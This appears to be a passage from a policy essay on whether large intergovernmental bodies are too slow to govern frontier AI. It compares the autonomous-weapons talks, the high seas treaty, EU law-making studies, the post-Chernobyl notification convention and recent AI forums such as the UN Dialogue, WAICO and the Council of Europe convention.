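After the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Diplomats are very slow" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). That explains part of the delay. In 2014 few governments had a settled position on autonomous weapons, and they didn't agree on what the term covered. Legal and military ministries had to study the subject, and diplomats had to learn which disagreements were about substance and which were about vocabulary. Any group working on a new technology would need time for this. The talks also lost a session to the pandemic.

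A reluctant state can add to the delay at each stage by holding out for a vague mandate, rejecting candidates for chair, paying its contributions late, reopening agreed passages or leaving its diplomats without instructions. Outsiders can rarely prove that the delay is deliberate, because an overworked ministry and an obstructive one may both fail to answer a delegate's request for instructions. Signs of obstruction include objections on unrelated subjects and new objections that keep appearing as others make concessions.

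Russia's conduct in November 2026 fits both descriptions. Its conditions on observers' speaking rights had nothing to do with how weapons select targets, and each concession during the last night led it to demand another. The United States was more straightforward, openly preferring voluntary norms to new prohibitions, and it criticised Russia's conditions on observers. Any government may refuse a treaty, but under consensus the American refusal also stopped everyone else.

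Russia also gave substantive reasons, arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that this law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. More meetings are unlikely to resolve this disagreement, since both sides have understood it for years.

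The CCW's size therefore explains little, since a body of six that included Russia and the United States would have stalled in the same way. With 128 members and a two-thirds rule, a proposal would need at most 86 votes, which supporters could probably find, given the campaign's count of 98 states. However, a vote could not have imposed a rule on either power, since each could have declined to join the protocol. Blocking the negotiations still helped them avoid a treaty that other governments could hold up as the standard for everyone.

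### The high seas treaty, stage by stage

The UN's treaty on biodiversity in the high seas took longer than the autonomous weapons talks have so far, but it produced a binding agreement. It covers waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, which make up nearly half of the Earth's surface. The General Assembly created an open-ended working group on the subject in November 2004, and the treaty entered into force in January 2026, more than 21 years later:

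| Stage | Dates | Duration | Meeting days (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group | November 2004 to June 2015 | 10 years 7 months | 41 |
| Preparatory committee | June 2015 to December 2017 | 2 years 6 months | 40 |
| Intergovernmental conference | December 2017 to June 2023 | 5 years 6 months | 62 |
| Ratification | June 2023 to January 2026 | 2 years 7 months | None |

Half of the total time passed before governments decided to develop a treaty. The working group first met 15 months after the Assembly created it, held no meetings in 2007 or 2009, and met for an average of about four days a year. The preparatory committee, which drew up recommendations on what a treaty should contain, met for roughly the same number of days in less than a quarter of the time.

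Governments needed about 143 days of meetings to get from the first discussion to an adopted text. At 30 days a year, they could have held those meetings in under five years instead of more than eighteen. This overstates the time they could have saved, because governments also change their positions between sessions, and delegates can't negotiate until ministries have decided what they want. Still, it suggests that the gaps between meetings caused more of the delay than the amount of discussion did.

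Some of the early delay came from states that doubted the need for a new treaty, including the United States, Russia, Japan and Iceland. The pandemic then left a gap of two and a half years between the conference's third session, in August 2019, and its fourth. The working group's procedures caused neither the doubts nor the gap, although deciding by consensus gave the doubting states more influence over the timetable than their numbers alone would have.

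The rules changed once formal negotiations began. The Assembly told the conference to make every effort to reach consensus, but allowed it to adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote if that failed. Delegates adopted the treaty without a vote on 19 June 2023. Russia distanced itself from the consensus but did not block it, because it knew that an objection would lead to a vote it was almost certain to lose. In the CCW, an objection is enough to block a decision.

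The number of meeting days probably doesn't explain the delay by itself. The high seas working group agreed to recommend a treaty after about 41 days, while the CCW has spent 111 days on autonomous weapons without agreeing to negotiate one. Weapons are the harder subject, because military powers expect to lose more from limits on them than from marine reserves, but the possibility of a vote probably also helped the high seas group agree.

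### What working groups contribute

The long early stage of the high seas talks did achieve something. In 2006 governments still disagreed about whether the existing law of the sea had a gap that a treaty should fill. By 2011 they had agreed on a package of topics to negotiate together:

- marine genetic resources and how to share the benefits from them
- protected areas and similar tools
- environmental impact assessments
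- help for poorer countries with skills and technology

European governments cared most about protected areas and many developing countries cared most about genetic resources, so each side accepted the other's topic in exchange for its own. Twelve years later, the same four topics formed the core of the treaty. Sixty states ratified it within 27 months of its adoption, perhaps partly because their ministries had known for years what it would cover.

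The CCW talks also narrowed differences. Members once disputed what an autonomous weapon was and now share a description of one, though Sari argues that it hides some disagreements. Such learning matters more for frontier AI, because few foreign ministries employ anyone who could judge a safety test or a rule on training compute. Governments that start negotiating before they understand a technology may well agree on the wrong rule, or on one that their own legislators reject.

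Small countries also gain from open meetings. A government with three diplomats in Geneva would be left out of private talks among the great powers, but it can attend an open-ended group, read the same draft as everyone else and propose changes. The CCW runs a sponsorship programme to help more countries attend. Attendance is still uneven, and only 85 parties took part in the half-hour annual meeting of 2025. If a body runs several groups at the same time, the smallest delegations have to miss some of them.

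These benefits are strongest early on. Once members understand the subject and have stated their positions, another year of the same discussion teaches them little and helps the states that want no rule. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argued in 2025 that the CCW had reached this point.

### Which remedies have helped

A deadline works best when the states that want a result can act after it passes. At a 2012 summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments promised that the General Assembly would decide by September 2015 whether to develop a high seas treaty. The working group, which had met for six years without recommending a treaty, recommended one in January 2015. Its members knew that the Assembly could vote on the question without their advice.

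The CCW's deadlines had less effect. Under the 2023 mandate, the expert group was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and to report to the Review Conference in any case. The group missed the first date but delivered its report ten weeks before the conference. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had also set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations, and members ignored it. When decisions require consensus, a deadline can even help opponents, because supporters accept weaker terms as time runs out to avoid ending up without an agreement. The concessions of 21 November, for example, came between midnight and 3:30 a.m.

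Supporters also asked for more meeting time. The seven countries that led the push for a treaty proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, and a Peruvian ambassador who chaired one of the conference's committees proposed 15 days in each of the next two years. Either proposal would have eased the shortage of session weeks, but a lack of time was not why some countries blocked the mandate.

A chair's single text has a better record. Instead of each delegation submitting its own draft, the chair writes one, collects comments and revises it. This avoids having to merge rival texts and lets the chair quietly drop ideas that few states support. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions of the Dutch chair's "rolling text" between November 2024 and September 2025. In September 2025, 42 states declared it a sufficient basis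 for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Support for a treaty was growing anyway, so the method doesn't explain all of this progress, but the text was more detailed than anything the group had agreed in the previous decade. The high seas negotiators had no full draft until 2019, almost fifteen years after the Assembly created the working group, but they adopted a treaty four years after that, despite the pandemic.

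Small drafting groups can also help, as long as the states outside the room trust those inside. In February 1999, talks on trade in genetically modified organisms collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia. Governments then formed five negotiating groups, whose spokespeople bargained at one table while other delegates watched. They adopted the Cartagena Protocol eleven months after the collapse, though growing public concern about modified crops may also have pushed them toward a deal. At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, fewer than thirty leaders drafted an accord, but several states that had not taken part refused to adopt it in the plenary. The plenary only took note of the accord, so the time saved by drafting it in a small group was of little use.

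A standing technical committee avoids several of the delays. Members agree on its mandate and membership rules in advance, so it can take up a new problem without another round of bargaining. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants has a committee of 31 experts that reviews each proposed chemical in fixed steps and can vote if it cannot reach consensus. The European Union proposed the pesticide endosulfan for review in 2007. India, a large producer, objected, but the committee voted to continue and recommended a ban in 2010. The plenary adopted the ban in 2011, with temporary exemptions for some uses.

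The Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters of listed chemicals to respect importing countries' decisions about them, has a similar committee. Its experts found that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria for listing, and the plenary first considered it in 2006. A handful of countries, including producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked the listing ever since, most recently in 2025. They can do this because the Rotterdam plenary can add a chemical only by consensus, whereas the Stockholm plenary can use a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. An expert committee can shorten the technical work to a few years, but it can do little when any one member of the plenary can block its advice indefinitely.

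## Do large bodies take longer in practice?

Individual negotiations can't show how much delay comes from size, because they also differ in subject, voting rule and politics. Following one body as it grows is a better test. The European Union grew from six members in 1972 to 28 in 2013, and its databases record when the European Commission, its executive, proposed each law and when the Council, where national ministers vote, adopted it.

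### The European Union before and after enlargement

Researchers usually study these dates with survival analysis, a method best known from medical studies of how long patients live. A proposal "survives" until governments adopt it, and researchers estimate how conditions such as the voting rule change its chance of adoption at any given moment. Unlike a simple average, the method can include proposals that were still pending when the data ended.

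Studies of the European Union disagree on whether adding members slows law-making. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub (2007) found that enlargement had sped up the most important types of legislation. In *Too big to run?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2011) found that a larger group slowed law-making down. The two studies covered different sets of laws. Golub used 1,669 directives, which set a goal and leave each country to decide how to reach it, from 1968 to the late 1990s. Hertz and Leuffen used every directive, regulation and decision that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006.

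A study's findings can depend on which laws it covers. In *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, König (2008) pointed out that directives rarely cover some contentious subjects, such as fisheries. Between 1987 and 1993, ministers had to discuss 362 disputed regulations but only 129 disputed directives. König also called Golub's conclusions about enlargement "speculative", because Golub had no measure of what the member governments wanted.

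Later work makes a large slowdown look unlikely. In *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022) analysed 1,124 directives from 1990 to 2019. Only the 1995 enlargement seemed to slow them down, while the 2004 enlargement had no significant effect. One would expect the opposite if numbers or diversity mattered most, because the 1995 entrants were Austria, Finland and Sweden, rich countries with much in common with the existing members, whereas the 2004 enlargement raised the membership from 15 to 25 and brought in eight formerly communist countries. In a follow-up, *The impact of the EU enlargement on the speed of decision-making*, they judged their estimates for 1995 unreliable and cautiously concluded that there had been no visible slowdown then either.

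Kaveshnikov and Domanov's most recent paper, *How the Enlargement Affects European Union Legislative Process* (2024), separates laws from the more technical acts that implement them, and finds that law-making sped up significantly at the moment of the 2004 enlargement. In the raw figures, the EU adopted more than 60 per cent of directives proposed after May 2004 within two years, compared with slightly less than half of those proposed earlier.

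Adding ten members is unlikely to have made the Council faster by itself. Kaveshnikov and Domanov think the most likely cause is the Council's improved working methods. The Council adopted new rules of procedure before the new members joined, and governments and the European Parliament also began to settle more laws early in the process. The estimates therefore show that a body can grow by two thirds without slowing down if it changes its procedures in time, but not what would have happened without those changes.

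Researchers agree more about voting. According to Häge's 2012 summary of earlier research, decisions are faster when ministers can use a qualified majority and slower when the European Parliament has a share in them. Schulz and König (2000) studied 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1995 and found that these two rules affected delay far more than anything else they measured. The main exception is Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), who found that the voting rule made no difference to how long directives took after 2004, perhaps because ministers now look for broad agreement even when they could vote.

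Disagreement among governments also slows decisions. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, examined about 9,500 EU proposals from 1984 to 1999 and estimated each government's position on each policy area from its parties' election manifestos. The further apart the most extreme governments were, the longer a proposal took. Manifestos are a rough guide to what a minister will accept on a particular law, but Golub also found, without using them, that extreme differences caused delay. König expected the EU to slow down when countries with unusual views joined, but thought a lower voting threshold could offset this.

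These studies cover thousands of laws but very few changes in EU membership. Between 1976 and 2006 the EU had only five sizes (9, 10, 12, 15 and 25 members), and major treaty reforms came within a few years of most enlargements. That leaves about four events for separating the effects of size from those of treaty reform. The EU is also a poor model for a UN treaty. It has a permanent executive to draft its proposals, its laws don't need ratification by each country, and even at its largest it had about a seventh of the UN's membership.

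### Thirty organisations compared

A study of many organisations can cover a much wider range of sizes. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, counted the decisions that the main intergovernmental bodies of 30 organisations made each year from 1980 to 2011. Half of the organisations were global and half regional. Some make hundreds of decisions a year and others about a dozen, so the researchers compared each organisation with its own past. Their short-term index measures a year's output against the previous three years and their long-term index against all previous years. A score of 1 means no change. They then estimated how the indices moved with membership, voting rules and other features:

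| Feature | Short-term output | Long-term output |
|---|---|---|
| More members | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More similar preferences among members | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More majority voting | No clear effect | Higher |
| More authority for independent bodies | Lower | Lower |

The membership result is weaker evidence against the objection than it looks. The estimated effect of one extra member on the long-term index is −0.002, with a standard error of 0.003. For a hundred extra members, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.4. By comparison, moving from an organisation with little majority voting to one with a good deal of it raised the index by 0.14. The data therefore can't rule out a large harmful effect of size or a smaller helpful one. The effect was significantly positive in one alternative version of the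 model and significantly negative in another.

The finding on preferences has similar problems. The researchers judged how alike an organisation's members were by how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly, but two countries that vote together on the Middle East may disagree about fishing or air traffic. The EU studies are better evidence on this point because they used positions on particular policy areas.

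Majority voting was again associated with higher output, at least over the long term. The estimate stayed positive in most checks, but lost statistical significance when Sommerer and colleagues stopped adjusting for events that affected every organisation in the same year. They had expected that giving more authority to an independent secretariat or court would also raise output, but found the reverse. They attribute this to the time and money governments spend watching a body they have empowered. Giving an AI agency a powerful staff may therefore not make it faster.

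However, the number of decisions is a poor measure of their importance. A body that passed fifty routine resolutions would score higher than one that agreed a single major treaty. For the UN, the researchers counted the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council, not those of the General Assembly.

### How long universal treaties take

Treaties open to nearly every country give a more direct idea of how long a first binding rule on AI might take. Five of the best known had very different histories:

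| Negotiation | Start | Adoption | Time to adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | April 1982 | 8 years 4 months | November 1994 |
| Doha Round of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | November 2001 | No overall agreement | – | Two separate parts, in 2017 and 2025 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | December 2011 | December 2015 | 4 years | November 2016 |
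| UN cybercrime convention | December 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years | Pending, needs 40 ratifications |
| World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | 3 years 5 months | Pending, annex unfinished |

Governments took an average of just over five years to adopt the four treaties they completed. That is far too slow for a rule containing technical thresholds, which can go out of date in six months. The average also understates the full time, because it counts from when governments agreed to negotiate, and they had usually discussed the subject for years before that.

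But size cannot explain differences this large. All five negotiations were open to well over a hundred governments, yet one took less than four years and another has failed to produce an overall agreement in a quarter of a century. The Doha Round covered farm subsidies, industrial tariffs, services and much else, and nothing was final until members had agreed on everything. WTO members made progress only when they settled single subjects separately, such as customs procedures and fishing subsidies.

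The Paris Agreement avoided the hardest argument by letting each country set its own emissions target, with no legal obligation to meet it. The agreement entered into force within eleven months of its adoption, partly because China and the United States joined at the same time in September 2016. The Law of the Sea Convention took more than twelve years to enter into force, largely because rich countries objected to its rules on deep-sea mining. Few of them joined until a second agreement rewrote those rules in 1994.

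Governments can also finish on time by postponing the hardest part. The Pandemic Agreement requires drug companies that take part in a new WHO scheme to share vaccines and medicines in return for rapid access to samples of dangerous pathogens. Negotiators could not agree on how the scheme would work, so they moved the details into an annex, which they planned to finish by May 2026. The agreement can't open for signature until members adopt the annex. An AI treaty that left its definition of a dangerous model to an annex could easily stall in the same way.

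### Five months after Chernobyl

The best evidence against the objection comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The IAEA then had about 110 member states, including both superpowers, and the Cold War was still going on. It nevertheless produced a binding rule within months:

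| Date in 1986 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 May | G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, call for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents |
| 14 May | The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposes an international early-warning system |
| 21 May | The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors calls for experts to draft two conventions |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from about sixty countries agree on both drafts in Vienna |
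| 26 September | The plenary adopts both conventions |
| 27 October | The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident enters into force |

Adoption came exactly five months after the accident, and entry into force came after six. The IAEA went through the same stages as other large bodies but shortened each one. A council of 35 members granted the mandate at a single meeting, so the full membership did not have to argue about it. The experts met for four weeks without a break, while the group on autonomous weapons has usually met for ten days a year.

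The accident had changed what governments wanted. Fallout had crossed dozens of borders, and nobody could dispute where it came from or that earlier warning would have helped. The Soviet Union was the state most likely to block the convention, and it might normally have resisted a duty to disclose its accidents, but it now had a reason to support the convention because it needed to repair its reputation.

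The duty was also narrow. If an accident releases radioactive material that could significantly affect another country, the state where it happened must promptly tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. The convention doesn't regulate how countries build or run their reactors. It makes notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary, which kept the most sensitive military secrets out of the negotiation.

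Until something goes wrong, the convention requires little of a government beyond naming a contact point and being ready to share information it would already be collecting. States could accept the convention by signature alone if their own laws allowed it, and only three had to accept it for it to enter into force.

The experts also had existing guidelines to work from. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the IAEA had prepared voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on exchanging information about radioactive releases that cross borders, which it published in 1984 and 1985. Governments were unwilling to make them binding at the time, but in 1986 the experts could turn much of this material into treaty language.

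Moving quickly meant accepting weaker terms. Each state judges for itself whether a release is significant enough to report, and the convention has no penalty for staying silent. The IAEA returned to a normal pace when it addressed the safety of the power plants themselves. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. It relies on national reports and review by other members, and sets no detailed technical standards. The IAEA's membership had hardly changed, but regulating reactors was much more expensive and intrusive than reporting accidents.

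### Could a crisis do the same for AI?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They describe the present obstacles as structural. The United States does not want to constrain its AI industry by treaty, China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models, and most other governments care more about access to AI than about regulating it. Better-designed summits would not change any of this. Just Security's *The tragedy of AI governance* similarly argues that governments must either rethink these incentives or wait for a crisis to make the need for rules obvious.

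According to the Chatham House paper, a crisis could help because it shortens timetables, weakens vetoes and lets a few officials or experts take decisions that would normally need wide agreement. The paper cites as precedents Chernobyl and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks. It says that a crisis often produces some kind of governance, but that the quality depends on how well governments have prepared, and that the opportunity passes as attention moves elsewhere. It doesn't present disasters as desirable or reliable.

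The response to Covid-19 supports that caution. The pandemic killed millions of people and affected every country, yet WHO members took almost two years from its start to begin negotiating a treaty and over three more years to adopt one. Every country had seen the problem, but by then they wanted different solutions. Poorer countries wanted guaranteed access to vaccines, while several richer ones wanted to protect their drug companies.

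The response to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan is an even closer comparison. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which then had fewer than 80 parties, to require stronger protection against radioactive releases, including upgrades to existing reactors where possible. In February 2015, after opposition from countries including the United States and Russia, the parties rejected the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. This smaller group failed to agree on binding rules after a major accident, although the larger IAEA had done so in 1986, apparently because the proposal would have cost the owners of old reactors a great deal.

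After an AI disaster, states would probably find it easiest to agree on a binding rule like the notification convention. They could promise to tell one another when someone steals a frontier model or when a company loses control of one in a way that threatens other countries. A limit on training would be more like the Swiss amendment, because it would burden a few powerful states with strong reasons to refuse.

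Even a duty to notify would be harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Sweden could detect Soviet fallout with its own instruments, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the data on AI failures. A government might not know that an incident had happened, and the company might dispute how serious it was. They also warn that how leaders describe an event affects whether people see it as an isolated fault or a common threat. If Washington and Beijing blamed each other for an AI-enabled attack, the attack could easily make agreement harder.

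Preparation is therefore the most useful part of their proposal. Chatham House observes that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. For that reason, it recommends treaty texts that governments can adopt quickly, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks already in them, and AI safety institutes with the authority to respond to emergencies. The notification convention fits this pattern, because its drafters could build on an existing organisation and set of guidelines. So even if a universal body spent years on a draft that nobody would yet sign, the draft could save time later.

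However, waiting works only if a disaster is bad enough to change governments' minds but not so bad that rules come too late. It also gives governments little control over the content of the first rule, because people tend to regulate the accident that has just happened. The 1986 convention addressed late warnings, the most obvious failure for countries outside the Soviet Union. No treaty addressed reactor safety until eight years later.

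### Separating size from disagreement

Negotiations between just two countries can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years, from 1982 to 1991, to negotiate START, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia negotiated its successor, New START, in about a year, from 2009 to 2010. Size can't explain the difference, because each treaty had only two parties. In 1982 the two governments deeply distrusted each other, but by 2009 both wanted a replacement quickly and could reuse many of the earlier treaty's methods.

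Comparing treaties on the same subject gives mixed results. The Council of Europe, then with about forty members, took four years and nine months to produce its cybercrime convention, from February 1997 to November 2001. The UN's 193 members took five years to produce theirs. The UN had a harder political task, since Russia had proposed the treaty and the General Assembly opened negotiations over Western opposition, by 79 votes to 60. But its drafters could borrow definitions and procedures from the earlier convention, and they could vote when consensus failed.

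A smaller group was much faster than the UN at negotiating a treaty against corruption. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and five other states took six months in 1997 to negotiate a convention against bribing foreign officials. The UN took almost three years, from December 2000 to October 2003, to produce a convention against corruption. But the OECD countries had been working on the subject since 1989, and their treaty dealt with one offence, while the UN's also covered prevention, many other crimes and the return of stolen money. The comparison is consistent with larger bodies being slower, but some of the difference comes from the UN treaty's wider scope.

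The statistical studies can't fully separate the effects of size and disagreement either, because new members usually bring new disagreements. *Business as usual*, a 2008 study of EU legislative output, found that a larger group did not significantly reduce the number of laws, but noted that the effects of size and diversity were hard to separate because the two rose together. The cleanest test would be an enlargement that added members whose views matched those of the existing ones. The EU's 1995 enlargement came closest, but Kaveshnikov and Domanov distrusted their own estimate for it.

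Size may cause delay mainly by making a strong objection more likely, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of disagreement. There is fairly strong evidence that disagreement slows decisions and that majority voting usually speeds them up. A separate effect of size is plausible, but nobody has measured it reliably, and no study has measured it for treaties among nearly two hundred governments.

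## What have AI forums of different sizes produced so far?

Governments have tried to agree on principles or rules for AI in groups ranging from seven members to 193. These efforts are too few for a statistical study, and they differ in much besides size. But they concern the same technology and began within a few years of one another, so they are more relevant to the question than treaties on fishing or nuclear accidents.

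Which countries take part also matters. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A forum that includes neither country covers about a tenth of that computing power at most, however many members it has.

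### The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. They needed almost two years to get from that promise to a first meeting:

| Step | Date | Full months since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Members adopt the Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | 0 |
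| A General Assembly resolution sets the terms of both bodies | August 2025 | 11 |
| The Assembly's president launches the Dialogue in New York | 25 September 2025 | 12 |
| The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members | February 2026 | 16 |
| The panel publishes a preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 21 |
| The Dialogue holds its first session, in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 21 |
| The Dialogue's co-chairs publish their summary | 8 September 2026 | 23 |
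| The Dialogue holds its second session, in New York | 3–4 May 2027 (planned) | 31 |

Agreeing the terms of two bodies that can't make rules took about half of the wait for the Geneva session. Once the panel existed, it produced its report within five months. The Assembly had appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. If the Assembly had required consensus, the American objection alone would have stopped the panel from starting.

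All 193 UN member states could attend the Geneva session, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The session had more than 3,000 participants and lasted two days, so nobody could have negotiated a text there. Instead, the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary of the discussion. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so no government had to accept any of it.

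Even so, the points of agreement are very general. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence", including two that few governments would dispute: that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that countries differ widely in their infrastructure, data and skills.

The consultations before the session, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, suggest why. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most of the other groups consulted put safety first. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and many worry more about being left without the technology. Including every country therefore changes what is negotiated as well as how quickly. Anyone who wants a universal forum to control frontier models will probably have to offer concessions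 on access to AI in return.

Neither body can negotiate a treaty, inspect a laboratory, demand information from a company or order anyone to respond to an emergency. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel has a three-year term. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, at which the next co-chairs are to work toward "common understandings" on priorities. Stokel-Walker quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, as saying that members can review and perhaps strengthen them only in 2027 or 2028.

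The panel estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. At that rate, they would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions.

Members set up the Dialogue as a space "to deliberate" (quoted in Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*), so it would be unfair to count its lack of binding rules as a failure. Governments can also act outside it. Any member may propose a resolution to the General Assembly at any time, and France, Spain and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, used the Geneva meeting to form a coalition on child safety. But none of this is a mandate to negotiate binding rules for frontier AI. If members granted one in May 2027 and then took five years, as they did with the UN cybercrime convention, they would adopt a text in about 2032.

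### China's new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

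CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) covered a foreign ministry briefing that put the number of founding members at 38 by 9 November. China became the first country to ratify the agreement on 6 November, through a one-sentence decision of its legislature's standing committee, which Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces. The ministry still described the organisation as being in preparation.

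WAICO's founding treaty went from proposal to signature in a year, which is fast for a treaty that creates an international body. The Paris Agreement, the UN cybercrime convention and the Pandemic Agreement each took more than three years to adopt. But WAICO's founders have promised one another very little about AI itself. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Its priorities are training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries' needs with technology that others can supply, and supporting the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), from a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, adds harmonising technical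 standards to the list.

The standards work could matter later if governments write the results into national law. How the organisation takes decisions would then become important. According to 孙 and 周, the founding agreement contains decision-making procedures, and the members will follow principles of sovereign equality and consultation. That language suggests consensus, but would also fit one vote per country.

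WAICO is therefore weak evidence that a middle-sized group can regulate AI quickly, but it shows that dozens of governments can sign a treaty within a year when a powerful sponsor wants one and joining requires little of them. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, so part of the preparation began well before Li's proposal.

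### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU. Preparatory work began in 2019, a drafting committee took over in 2022, and 57 countries took part in the negotiations, according to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024). These countries included the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024, nearly five years after the preparatory work began and about two years after the committee started.

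The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. In a statement carried by JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, called it an open treaty with "a potentially global reach" and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which ten, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on the first day. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

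The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the other four must come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. More than two years after it opened for signature, the treaty does not bind anyone.

Some accounts greatly overstate how many countries have signed the treaty. In February 2025, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues wrote in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that the 46 member states and 36 other countries had signed it. By the treaty database's dates, it had 11 signatories at the time. The mistake matters because this was the only binding treaty they cited in arguing for a loose network of forums over a central body.

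The size of the group can't explain the slow ratification, since each government ratifies on its own. The UN's high seas treaty received sixty ratifications within 27 months of its adoption, while the convention had received one after the same length of time. Governments may see little reason to hurry. Ratifying was unusually easy for the EU, because it already had a detailed AI law and declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that law.

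Other parties could do much less. The convention sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. A government can apply the principles directly to companies, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. Governments can also exempt activities that protect their national security. If the United States ratified the convention, American companies would still not have to submit frontier models for testing.

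### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

A group of leaders addressed frontier AI much more directly on 21 September 2026, as the General Assembly's annual high-level week began. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan. The statement remained open to other leaders.

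The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

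The last request comes closest to a binding system, but the signatories asked governments only to "explore" one. Opponents of a treaty can accept such a mandate for years, as they did in the talks on autonomous weapons. The signatories addressed the first request, for mandatory testing, to the companies themselves, but testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Most of these companies are based in countries whose leaders did not sign.

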